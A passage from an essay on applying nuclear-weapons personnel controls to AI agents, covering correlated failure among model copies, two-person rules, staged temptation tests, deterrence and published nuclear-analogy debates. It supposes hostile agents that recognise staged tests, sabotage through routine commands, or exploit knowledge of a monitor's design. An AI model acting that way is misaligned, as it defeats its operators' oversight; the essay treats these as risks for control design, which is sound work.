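| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies of one model |
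|---|---|---|
| Average number untrustworthy | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that none are | Practically zero | 96% |
| Chance that both members of a pair are | 0.16% | 4% |
| Chance that all are | Practically zero | 4% |

A two-person rule cuts the risk from employees by a factor of 25, but pairing two copies of the same model doesn't reduce it. Removing one bad copy doesn't help either, because the others have the same flaw. Nadella has called for a separate model to verify high-impact decisions, which addresses this problem, though models from different developers can also fail together. The table overstates how alike copies are, because they can behave differently when given different instructions, and an attacker might hijack only one.

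One advantage of shared flaws is that testing one copy of a model gives evidence about all the copies. An operator can also record everything an agent does and put a model through 10,000 staged temptations, which no air force could do with each of its officers. But the model may recognise that a temptation is staged. It also has no private life in which a problem might show before it affects the work, so it gives few of the signs that commanders look for. According to the GAO, these include debts, unexplained wealth and misuse of drugs or alcohol.

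An operator also has little to threaten an agent with. An officer who misuses a weapon risks prison and the loss of a career, and may lose friends among colleagues. Inspection games showed that deterrence requires a violator with something to lose, and nobody knows whether a hostile agent would mind losing its access. Operators should therefore borrow the limits that nuclear forces place on trusted staff, but be much slower to assume that an agent will respect those limits for the reasons people do.

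### Published arguments over nuclear analogies

Most published arguments about nuclear analogies concern how governments might stop dangerous AI from spreading, rather than how an operator should check an agent. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies could cause catastrophes and depend on scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for one, advanced chips for the other), but they think the differences matter more. Enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, whereas a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone design a poison. Governments also lack a monopoly on AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero would therefore concentrate on rules for behaviour instead of restricting access to the technology.

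Their case against the analogy is persuasive for arms control but weaker for the controls an operator places on its own agents. A company decides what its agents may do on its own systems, whether or not anyone else can download a similar model. But the operator is still affected by the lack of a clear line between peaceful and harmful uses, because the same command can be routine maintenance in one session and sabotage in another.

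*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that nuclear weapons would be far easier to manage than AI smarter than people. Weapons don't make plans or improve themselves, and building one in a laboratory doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Today's agents already plan their work, and operators can copy them easily, so those two differences matter now. It also argues that humanity would get only one chance with superintelligence. That doesn't apply to today's agents, whose operators have been able to learn from several break-ins.

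One of the page's contrasts also makes nuclear engineering look more predictable than it was. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it, as the page points out, but it is harder to predict how a bomb will behave in a fire. Weapon designers were confidently wrong about safety until accidents and experiments corrected them. Those mistakes are part of why the nuclear record is useful to AI operators.

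Klyman and Piliero do want to borrow one nuclear practice, sharing safety technology with rivals. They write that the United States shared the technology of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. They also quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that a country would be glad for its competitors to use. The incentive is similar, because a rival's accident can harm everyone, but the technology is harder to match. A coded lock can remain secure when an opponent knows how it works, as long as the code stays secret, whereas publishing an AI monitor's design could reveal what the monitor misses. The lock also has to prevent only one act, detonation, while an AI agent can do harm through thousands of ordinary actions. The nearest equivalent may be a lock on a few permissions, such as making payments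 or deleting backups, with the key held by a person whose access the agent doesn't have.
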